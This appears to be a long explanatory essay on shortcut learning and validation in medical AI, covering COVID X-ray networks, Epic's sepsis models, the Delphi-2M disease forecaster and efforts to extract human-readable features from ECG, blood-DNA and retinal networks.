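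Testing a network at another hospital can remove the link between the shortcut and the disease. But a lower score there does not necessarily mean that the network used a shortcut, because the new hospital may have harder cases or define the disease differently. The score can even rise if the new hospital's labels are cleaner than the training labels, as Zech and colleagues point out. So researchers need to explain a drop, much as geneticists ask for evidence about why a replication failed.

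### Shortcuts that work in more than one place

In the first year of the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network from similar data. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the negative ones came from the NIH collection. The network could therefore separate positive from negative X-rays using any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the arrows that authors add to published figures.

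The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The team then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. Those networks also did much worse on the other dataset, and simpler networks had the same problem. The original networks' performance still dropped on the Spanish X-rays when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so different definitions of a positive case are unlikely to explain the drop.

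The most convincing evidence came from editing the images. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the predictions moved in the direction the markers suggested. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image, where they tended to be in positive cases, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Anyone with image-editing software could repeat these tests without knowing how the network works.

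The networks may also have learned some real signs of the disease. The team trained an image generator to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones. It changed the markers and borders, but it also clouded the lungs, as the disease does.

Some shortcuts also worked in both datasets. A network could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed front to back or back to front, in both American and Spanish images. If men test positive more often in both places, recognising men will improve the score in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. That goes a little beyond their measurements, because they did not work out how much of the surviving half depended on shared shortcuts. But they are right that a good score at a second hospital can't show that a network has found a real pattern.

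Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that could work in almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that detects tubes would score well wherever doctors use them, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

A similar problem affected a sepsis prediction model used at hundreds of US hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It regularly updates its estimate of each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff.

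Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63 in an outside test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It sent alerts for 18% of stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

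Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the CDC use, and it excluded scores produced after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's definition was not the clinically useful one, though its analysis was not wrong.

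*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports a later analysis of 77,000 adults, which shows how much the timing mattered.

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect a serious infection. Before they ordered one, the model was barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect its input data reflected the doctors' suspicions, through the tests and treatments they had ordered.

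Doctors order cultures and antibiotics for suspected sepsis in every hospital, so this shortcut would work elsewhere too. Another hospital that counted scores from the whole stay would probably also have found a high AUC. The test exposed the problem because the researchers changed which scores counted, not just the hospital.

Complexity also had little to do with the failure. The model was a form of logistic regression, which a person can read because it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. But Epic owned the model and sold it to hospitals as a finished product. An outsider with the list of inputs could have noticed that it included antibiotics and asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or treatment.

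Later tests elsewhere were also disappointing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and gives an average AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. Responding to a study that found the alerts came late, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and that a lower threshold would give earlier warnings. That is true, but AUC does not depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain a low AUC.

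### The replacement

Epic released a second version in 2022, which combines many small decision trees and which hospitals can tune on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions during 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Orders for antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests are signs that doctors suspect sepsis. When the team counted only scores from before the first such order, the new version's AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90, so it seems to have learned something besides what the doctors already suspected.

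All four systems had tuned the model on their own patients first, so this was not quite an external validation. The alerts were also live, and the study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order them could help make the prediction come true. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, which is reassuring, although the old version had been sending alerts then too.

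A smaller study, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), avoids both problems. The team tested the untuned version at three hospitals near Boston while it ran without alerting staff. The 31,951 hospitalisations included 1,049 cases of sepsis. The team scored the same predictions in two ways and got very different results.

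| Method | AUC | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| One score per hospitalisation | 0.86 | 6 |
| A new score every hour | 0.62 | 24 |

In the first method, which is the usual one in medical journals, evaluators represent a patient with sepsis by the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and any other patient by the highest score of the whole stay. This overstates the model's accuracy. Evaluators can identify those eight hours only once they know when sepsis began, and they ignore false alarms from earlier in those patients' stays. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly, with a median stay of under five hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. In the second method, evaluators check at each hour whether the patients with the highest recent scores develop sepsis in the next eight hours.

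The first method is a reasonable way to check whether the model ever flags the right patients, but a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert needs the second. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for a few hours so that staff get fewer of them. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this silencing, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

Tuning may improve these results. When Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions of sepsis within 12 hours, the AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, though their method also differed in other ways. Staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

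### Looking for shortcuts directly

Testing a network at one hospital after another until a shortcut stops working is a slow way to find the shortcut. Researchers have several more direct checks, and they can run all of them without being able to read the network's rule.

One way to check for a shortcut is to train a second network to predict the suspected nuisance factor from the same input, as Zech and colleagues did with the hospital. The shortcut is probably unavailable if the second network fails, but even if it succeeds, the original network may not use the shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies a related idea to datasets, using "detective" networks that each respond to one irrelevant property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive cases from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut.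 This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, and none in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Finding none doesn't rule out shortcuts based on properties that weren't tested.

Another check is to hide the part of the image that should matter. A network that still detects lung disease with the lungs covered must be using something else. *Mask of Truth*, published in 2025, used this check and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. It found no sign of a shortcut in networks that detect glaucoma from photographs of the eye, but warns that a network can use the wrong feature within the right region. Editing one feature at a time, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, is more precise. *RoentMod*, from March 2026, presents an AI model that makes such edits to chest X-rays to reveal shortcuts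 and help correct them.

Researchers can also balance the data so that the nuisance factor no longer predicts the answer. In the pneumonia experiment, giving both hospitals the same disease rate lowered the AUC on familiar hospitals from as much as 0.899 to 0.739. The AUC in Indiana was then about the same, so the lower score was a better estimate of how the model would perform at a new hospital. But balancing usually means discarding data, and it works only for factors that people have identified and recorded.

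A knee study suggests that researchers may miss many factors. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study, to predict things that a knee should not reveal. The AUC was 0.73 for predicting whether a patient avoided beer and 0.63 for refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the networks used differences between clinics and X-ray machines, and that a network could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray. The team had little success in removing such clues. When they blocked one, the network used another that it had not used before.

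An implausible prediction works much like a negative control. Suppose a team reports that a network can detect the early stages of some brain disease from knee X-rays, with an AUC of 0.70. If the same type of network predicts whether patients drink beer from the same images with an AUC of 0.73, the team's score is weak evidence of a biological link.

The beer result is not necessarily an artefact of the equipment. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 paper on the language people use about AI, calls such tasks obviously impossible for a model with any real understanding. But men and women differ in both their knees and their drinking habits, so a network could predict beer drinking a little better than chance in any clinic by recognising sex. That pattern would be real in the population and would pass external validation, but it would not show what beer does to knees.

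Shortcuts remain a concern with newer medical models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names them as a major reason so few of the COVID-19 imaging models were fit for clinical use, and notes that adding data does not necessarily help. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) points out that developers now often train one large general model on medical images and build many diagnostic tools on top of it, so a shortcut in the general model can spread to all of them. If two tools built on the same model agree about a patient, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It is unclear how many products in use today are affected.

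### Delphi-2M in Denmark

Delphi-2M, the model that forecasts more than a thousand diseases, is the strongest recent case of a rule that people can't read but that works in new people. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues built it by modifying GPT-2, an early language model that predicts the next word in a sequence (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025). Delphi-2M predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come, using their past diagnoses, their age at each, and their sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking.

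For each disease $i$, the model gives a rate per day, $\lambda_i$. The probability that disease $j$ is the next event, and the probability that it occurs within a year if its rate stays constant, are

$$P(j \text{ is next}) = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \qquad P(j \text{ within a year}) = 1 - e^{-365.25\,\lambda_j}$$

For example, a rate of 0.00003 per day is a risk of about 1.1% over a year. The model updates the rates each time a new diagnosis appears in the record.

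The team trained the model on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and tested it in several ways.

| Test | People | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Next diagnosis, in participants not used for training | 100,639 | 0.76 |
| Diagnoses ten years ahead, in the same participants | 100,639 | 0.70 |
| One year of later diagnoses, UK Biobank | 471,057 | 0.69 |
| One year of later diagnoses, Denmark | 1.93 million | 0.67 |

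The top figure is somewhat inflated because some diagnoses follow one another within weeks, such as when doctors refine an initial diagnosis. The last two tests are the ones to compare. In both, the team stopped the records at a fixed date, skipped a year, and used the model to predict the diagnoses of the year after that. Most of the people in the UK test had been in the training data, although their later diagnoses had not. None of the Danes had been in it, and the team ran the model on them without changing any of its 2.2 million internal numbers.

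The drop from 0.69 to 0.67 is small, especially given that the Danish data were less complete. They lacked information on weight, smoking and drinking, and the team had to convert older diagnoses from a previous coding system. Diseases that were easier to predict in Britain were generally also easier to predict in Denmark, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two sets of AUCs.

An AUC of 0.67 still means only modest accuracy for any one person. In simulations of people's futures from age 60, about 17% of the predicted diagnoses in the first year were right, compared with 12% to 13% using only age and sex. The model roughly matched standard risk scores for heart disease and dementia, but a single blood test, HbA1c, predicted diabetes better.

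People can also check whether the predicted rates match the number of cases that occur. Statisticians call this calibration too, but it is different from calibration with negative controls. Within UK Biobank, the match was close in each five-year age group. This check is needed because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks people. If the model predicted twice the true risk for every Dane, its AUC in Denmark would be the same as if it predicted the true risks, but a doctor who used its predictions to decide on treatment would treat too many people.

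Shmatko and colleagues also found that Delphi-2M had learned large effects of how diagnoses are recorded. UK Biobank gathers diagnoses from hospitals, family doctors, registries and the participants themselves, but it doesn't have every source for every person. Someone whose hospital records are missing will appear never to have had the diseases that only hospitals record. Delphi-2M predicts these diseases at ten times the rate, on average, in people who already have another hospital diagnosis. For septicaemia, a bloodstream infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the rate is eight times as high. Part of the difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker, but the team concludes that part comes from the gaps in the data.

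Recruitment also affected the data. People had to be alive to join UK Biobank, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before they joined. The risk of death therefore seems to jump from zero when people join, which is also when staff recorded their weight, smoking and drinking. To keep the model from learning a false link between these factors and the jump, the team randomly shifted their recorded dates. The team says this probably also weakened the model's estimates of the factors' true effects.

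The Danish test makes several explanations for the model's success unlikely. It included 1.9 million people, too many for chance to explain the result, and the model could not have memorised any of them. The Danish diagnoses came mainly from a national hospital register that covers the whole population, so the mix of sources in the British data and the health of the British volunteers can't explain much of the accuracy in Denmark. A model that relied mostly on those features of the British data should have done far worse there.

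A model can learn habits of medical care in Britain and use them to predict successfully in Denmark if the two countries share them. Both routinely give people with diabetes the extra eye examinations that worried the Danish semaglutide team. People who are often in hospital also have more tests, and so receive more diagnoses. In one participant, a series of digestive diagnoses raised the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold shortly before doctors found the cancer. Those diagnoses may have been separate illnesses that raised the risk, or the first symptoms of a cancer that was already there. The forecast would be equally accurate either way, and Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the model's associations as causes.

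The AUC also tests everything the model has learned about a disease at once. Unlike a genetic replication, which confirms a particular variant, a good score for pancreatic cancer in Denmark does not confirm that any particular earlier diagnosis matters. Researchers have to state and test that narrower claim separately. The result also provides little evidence about countries with poorer records or different health systems, since Britain and Denmark are both wealthy and have universal public healthcare.

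How much the shared habits matter depends on what the model is used for. A health service planning its hospital beds needs to know how many diagnoses doctors will make, so a model that has learned how doctors behave is useful. The same model could do harm if it were used to choose whom to screen for hidden disease, because it might direct tests towards people who already get plenty of them.

A version of Zech and colleagues' hospital-only ranking would help to measure the problem. Researchers could give a very simple model only each Dane's age, sex and number of past hospital contacts, and see how much of the 0.67 it reproduces. They could also test Delphi-2M on people who all had the same examination whatever their medical history, such as participants in a screening trial, because doctors' suspicions did not decide who was tested.

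## Can people be shown what the system saw?

Testing a network on new patients measures how accurate its rule is but doesn't reveal what the rule is. Researchers can sometimes express part of the rule as a feature that a person can measure, such as the shape of a line on a heart tracing. Other people can then test that feature on their own patients without the network. Researchers have tried this with heart tracings, blood samples and photographs of the eye. In the heart and eye studies, the features they found account for only part of the networks' accuracy.

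### A slur on a heart tracing

Sudden cardiac death kills about 300,000 people a year in the United States. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the abnormal heart rhythms (arrhythmias) that cause it, but doctors struggle to tell who needs one. They rely mainly on an ultrasound measurement of how much blood the left side of the heart pumps with each beat.

In June 2026, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a network in *Nature* that estimates the risk from a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports that they used more than 440,000 Swedish ECGs matched to death certificates. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, they trained the network on 30% of the data, developed their analysis on another 30%, and locked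 away the remaining 40%. They planned to retrain the network on the first 60% after review, allow no further changes, and then test it on the locked data.

This prevents the kind of reuse that misled Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst. The AUC was 0.837 on the development data. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports 0.872 on the locked data, so reuse did not produce the earlier score. The final network also had twice as much training data, which may explain the improvement. The team also tested the network in two other countries.

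| Data | What the network had to predict | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 119,541 locked ECGs | Sudden cardiac death within a year | 0.872 |
| A large US health system | Two dangerous arrhythmias | 0.822 |
| A hospital registry in Taiwan | Cardiac arrests caused by arrhythmia | 0.767 |

In the locked Swedish data, the network put 2.2% of the sample in a high-risk group, which had a 7.0% annual rate of sudden cardiac death. Low ultrasound readings identified 1.9% of the sample, whose annual rate was 4.6%. The two methods mostly found different people, since only 13.9% of the network's high-risk group had a known low reading.

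To find out what the network was responding to, the team built a second network that generates ECGs. It started with a real ECG from a low-risk patient and altered it step by step, guided by the first network's risk score, until it had a high-risk version of the same trace. People could then compare the two. Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, such as axis deviation, a tilt in the overall direction of the heart's electrical signal. One new change appeared in the lead called aVL, one of the 12 angles from which an ECG records the heart. The main spike there came down in a slur instead of a sharp drop.

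The team then turned the slur into numbers. If $v_t$ is the voltage at one instant and $v_{t+1}$ the voltage at the next, the first and second differences are

$$\Delta_t = v_{t+1}-v_t \qquad \Delta^2_t = \Delta_{t+1}-\Delta_t$$

The first difference measures how steeply the line moves, and the second difference measures how abruptly its steepness changes. Both are smaller for a slurred spike than for a sharp one, and anyone with a digital ECG can calculate them. The team checked whether real patients with smaller differences were more likely to die suddenly, and they generally were. This check was necessary because the altered ECGs show only what raises the network's score, so if the network had relied on a shortcut, the second network would have drawn that shortcut into the altered ECGs.

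### What the referees wanted to know

One referee called the finding "striking and almost startling", and was surprised that so much depended on one lead. The referee asked whether the team had repeated the experiment with the second network, and how well aVL alone predicted sudden death. Obermeyer's team replied that it had run the experiment several times and that the change in aVL was consistently the easiest to see. It also trained a separate network on each lead and calculated the two differences in each. These results come from the early version of the network, which flagged the riskiest 1.8% of ECGs.

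| Method | AUC | Annual sudden deaths among the riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Network using all 12 leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |
| Network using only lead V5 | 0.82 | 4.7% |
| Network using only aVL | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Second difference in V5 | 0.62 | 1.6% |
| Second difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| First difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |

The rate among all patients was about 0.5%, so the slur does identify people at higher risk. But its AUC is only 0.08 above guessing, compared with 0.34 for the full network. By that rough measure, the feature that people can see has about a quarter of the network's predictive power. People happen to notice the change in aVL, but several other leads predict risk as well or better. The team had not expected this, and suggests that the features reflect some process spread throughout the heart muscle.

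Another referee asked whether the slur gave cardiologists any information they couldn't already get from axis deviation. When the team put both into one statistical model, along with heart rate and the standard ECG intervals, the first difference in aVL predicted sudden death about as strongly as axis deviation did. The second difference in aVL was not a statistically significant predictor of sudden death, but it was for recorded arrhythmias.

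Both referees wanted measures that show how a test performs when the event is rare. The early version had an AUC of 0.84, but it caught about 20% of the sudden deaths, and about 94% of the ECGs it flagged were not followed by a sudden death within a year. The ultrasound did slightly worse on both measures.

A referee also asked how a new hospital would choose a cut-off if it did not know how risk varied among its patients. The team responded by applying the Swedish cut-off unchanged in the United States, where it flagged 22.6% of ECGs instead of 1.8%. Of the flagged ECGs, 10.9% were followed by a dangerous arrhythmia within a year. The team attributes the difference to a sicker and more unequal population. It adds that US hospitals receive more money when they document these arrhythmias, so they probably look harder for them. That might be why the network predicted them better in the United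 States than in Sweden, where it was trained.

The first referee suggested moving the foreign results to a supplement or dropping them, because the patients and outcomes were too different from the Swedish ones. The team kept them for a good reason. Death certificates can be wrong about the cause of a sudden death, a recorded arrhythmia need not be fatal, and the Taiwanese cases came from emergency patients. A network that predicts all three outcomes is unlikely to be relying on the flaws of any one of them. The team had also tested the network on cardiac arrests not caused by arrhythmia, which are close to a negative control. The AUC was only 0.59, as one would hope.

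A referee was disappointed that Obermeyer's team would not release the network's internal numbers, which other researchers would need to run it. The team said it wanted to release them but was unsure how European data-protection law would apply. It pointed out that other researchers could still test the slur, because they could calculate the differences from any ECG.

### An Alzheimer's test rebuilt from 11 numbers

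In January 2026, two companies reported a similar attempt with a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a neural network with seven billion parameters, trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Blood contains DNA fragments from dying cells, which Prima Mente used Pleiades to classify people by. It trained the classifier on 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. Goodfire, which develops tools for looking inside neural networks, then tried to work out what the classifier relied on.

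In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the team first trained small models to read particular facts from the network's internal activity. These models could accurately recover a fragment's length and chemical marks, but its location in the genome was harder to recover. This showed what information was available, but not what the classifier used. The team therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits internal activity into many components, and traced which ones affected the diagnosis. Nine components accounted for most of the effect, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. Researchers had linked Alzheimer's to the chemical marks before, but not to length.

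Goodfire then built a much simpler model from fragment lengths alone. It calculated seven measures, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate inputs. The team selected from these candidates in 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 resamples. It combined these 11 by logistic regression, the same readable kind of formula as Epic's first sepsis model.

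On 25 people from a different study, the simple model had an AUC of 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.95. The true figure could be anywhere from barely above guessing to close to perfect. Similar models based on the chemical marks, or on which types of cell the DNA came from, scored 0.55 and 0.54. Goodfire concludes that fragment length carries over to new people better than these older measures. That may be right, but 25 people are too few to tell, since the interval for the chemical marks runs from 0.29 to 0.79. Combining all three kinds of measure gave 0.84, which is no more certain.

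The resampling offers less protection against chance findings than it seems to. With 2,478 candidates and 81 people, some candidates will separate the patients from the controls by luck, and they will tend to do so in most resamples too, because every resample is drawn from the same people. Only the 25 new people provide a test of whether this happened. Goodfire also reports that the model failed to detect Parkinson's disease (an AUC of 0.51) and suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a model that did not work on new data would give the same result.

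Goodfire warns that fragment length may reflect the disease or may be an artefact of data collection. For example, blood cells that burst while a sample waits in the laboratory release longer pieces of DNA. If a clinic processed patients' samples more slowly than those of healthy volunteers, the two groups would differ in fragment length for a reason unrelated to Alzheimer's. The team reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person. Ranking cancels any change that affects all regions equally, but not one that affects some regions more than others.

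### Sex in photographs of the eye

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists could not do this and had not known it was possible. The task has little medical use, but it is a good test of whether people can learn from a network, because the right answer is easy to obtain for every photograph.

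Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained their own network to identify a person's sex from UK Biobank photographs, and it was right 82.9% of the time. They covered each part of an image in turn with a grey square to see where the network's answer changed. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve and blood vessels enter the eye, mattered in about 80% of the images they examined. After looking through hundreds of photographs, they noticed that the angle between certain vessels differed between men and women. They taught this difference in an online quiz, which 210 people completed. After 50 practice images, the average score was 54%, about 4 percentage points better than guessing, while the network was about 33 points better.

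Their letter responded to a paper with the same title, in which Yamashita and colleagues (2020) had started from clinical knowledge instead. They measured colours, vessel angles and the shape of the optic disc in 112 young volunteers, combined the most useful measurements in a formula, and reported an accuracy of 77.9%. The figure is much more likely to be an AUC, because no whole number of correct answers out of 112 comes to 77.9%, and a later study by the same team, *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, describes it as one. An accuracy of 77.9% would be unimpressive, because 76 of the volunteers were men and answering "man" every time would score 67.9%.

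An AUC of 0.78 would be about 60% of the way from guessing (0.5) to Poplin's network (0.97). This probably overstates how well the human measurements do, because Yamashita's team tested about 40 of them on the same people without correcting for the number of tests, as Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*. Poplin's score is also near the top of the range for networks. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, a network that had to handle many different eye diseases reached only 0.80.

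Delavari and colleagues used a more careful method, with three separate sets of images. They trained a network on the first set and used it to make photographs look more male or more female. It added thick vessels and a dark ring around the optic disc to the male versions. They drew up 14 measurements from such clues and tested them on 100 new images, where nine differed between men and women. They then tested those nine on another 400 images, where five differed again. The table shows six of the nine, with the differences in standard deviations.

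| Measurement | First 100 images | Next 400 images | Held up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Area covered by vessels | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Size of the central zone without vessels | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every difference shrank, as expected from the winner's curse. The difference in optic disc size had a p-value below 0.0001 in the first test, and both this team's network and earlier ones had highlighted the disc. A team that stopped after the first test could have published a convincing paper about it.

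Even the five results that passed the correction are somewhat doubtful. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. With ordinary two-sided tests and the same correction, only three of the five would have passed. The 400 images also came from 297 people, so the analysis treated some people's two eyes as independent. The brightness result has the best support, because Yamashita's team had also found that the area around the disc was darker in men.

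The surviving differences are too small to explain the network's accuracy. If a measurement varies in the usual bell-shaped way in both sexes, and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The largest surviving difference, 0.30, gives an AUC of 0.58. If the five were independent, combining them would give about 0.65. The real figure is probably lower, because three of the five are different ways of measuring the same network of vessels. Delavari's own network scored 0.785 on photographs from the same hospital, so at least half of its margin over guessing remains unexplained.

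It is also uncertain whether the network uses the features that people found. Delavari and colleagues say that it does, because the ideas came from the network. But their main network was too complex to give clear pictures, so they took the ideas from a simpler, less accurate one. A more direct test would lighten the ring around the disc in a photograph and check whether the main network's answer changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on chest X-rays.

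People can learn to use the features, at least to some extent. The Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* reports that researchers taught the features to 26 eye specialists and 31 other people. Both groups averaged 50% at identifying sex before the training, and both could identify it afterward. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari and colleagues applied the approach to a more useful question, whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women.

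### What other people can do with a feature

Once researchers have described a feature, a sceptic can test it without the network, its training data or help from the people who built it. This matters most for the ECG study, because its network is unavailable. A hospital in another country could now calculate the differences in its own old ECGs and check whether they predict sudden death.

Such a test could be fairly small. An AUC of 0.58 corresponds to a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations. By the usual formula, detecting that with 80% power takes about 190 people who died suddenly within a year of an ECG and 190 who did not. The first group is hard to find because, at the Swedish rate, it would take about 37,000 ECGs to yield 190 such cases. The hospital would therefore need a large archive, but it would have to analyse only a few hundred of the recordings.

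Describing the feature also lets people propose specific alternative explanations. If a score is unreadable, people can test whether it reflects axis deviation only by measuring how much the two overlap. With the slur, cardiologists can look at the ECGs and suggest known conditions that resemble it, and Obermeyer's team had to show that these did not account for it. With fragment length, a laboratory with no knowledge of neural networks could draw blood from a few volunteers, process half of each sample immediately and the other half a day later, and check whether the model's 11 numbers change.

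A simple model also has fewer ways to go wrong unnoticed than the network it came from. It can use only the 11 numbers that people gave it, while a network with seven billion internal numbers could also be responding to something nobody has thought to check. Simple models are usually less accurate, and Goodfire's comparison of its full classifier with "leading proteomic biomarkers" does not show how much accuracy the simple version loses.

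### The trouble with a good explanation

When people can describe a feature, they also tend to look for an explanation, and explanations are more persuasive than they should be. Obermeyer's team suggests that the slur comes from fibrosis, a scarring of the heart muscle that could break up the electrical signal. MRI scans of some of the high-risk patients showed subtle scarring. The explanation is plausible, but doctors tend to order heart scans for people they are already worried about, so the scanned patients may not be typical. Obermeyer calls the link preliminary because nobody has confirmed it with tissue samples, and a referee asked the team to label it as speculation.

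How much an explanation should count depends on how easily people could have found one for a false result:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{explanation found, if the feature is real})}{P(\text{explanation found, if it is not})}$$

Suppose experts can think of a plausible mechanism for 95% of real features and 80% of false ones. Finding a mechanism then multiplies the odds that a feature is real by only about 1.2. Passing a test on new data multiplies the odds by 16 if real features pass 80% of the time and false ones 5%.

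The eye studies suggest that explanations are easy to come up with. Delavari and colleagues propose that men have more prominent vessels because the male retina needs more energy. Researchers would probably have explained the optic disc finding too, if it had held up. Dieck and colleagues had an attractive theory. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a patchwork in the retina that a network could detect.

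The team tested this theory on photographs of people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork. If the theory were right, the network should have had trouble recognising them as female. It classified 33 of the 36 photographs as female, and the team gave the theory up. Researchers could test the fibrosis theory in a similar way by scanning people with and without the slur, chosen by the ECG alone, and having someone who does not know which group each person is in look for scarring.

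Praise from experts does not replace such tests either. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, quotes Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who wrote the commentary on the ECG study in *Nature* and sees the study as evidence that deep learning can move "beyond prediction, towards scientific discovery". Lai also refereed the study, according to *Scientific American*, so the commentary is not a second, independent opinion. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist not involved in the study, said that much more research was needed before doctors used such findings to choose patients for defibrillators.

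### Is a good record enough?

Most of what these networks have learned remains unreadable, which raises the question of whether people can be justified in relying on it. Philosophers were already debating this question about computer simulations. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of this. A simulation with billions of steps is essentially opaque to any human.

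Trained networks are harder to understand than climate simulations. Scientists choose a simulation's equations and know what each one stands for, whereas the numbers in Obermeyer's network came from training, and nobody knows what most of them represent. But opacity in Humphreys's sense can decrease over time, and discovering the slur reduced it a little.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that a person is justified in believing the result of an opaque process if the process is reliable, meaning that it gives true results most of the time. The opacity doesn't have to be removed. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks on the program and its results, agreement between different models, a history of success or failure with similar methods, and the knowledge of experts. The ECG network has some of this evidence, such as the checks on its results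 using the locked data and the foreign patients. But experts who had never noticed the pattern can't vouch for it, and similar methods have little history of success or failure.

Medicine gives this view some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They had good reason to, because they could see that it worked.

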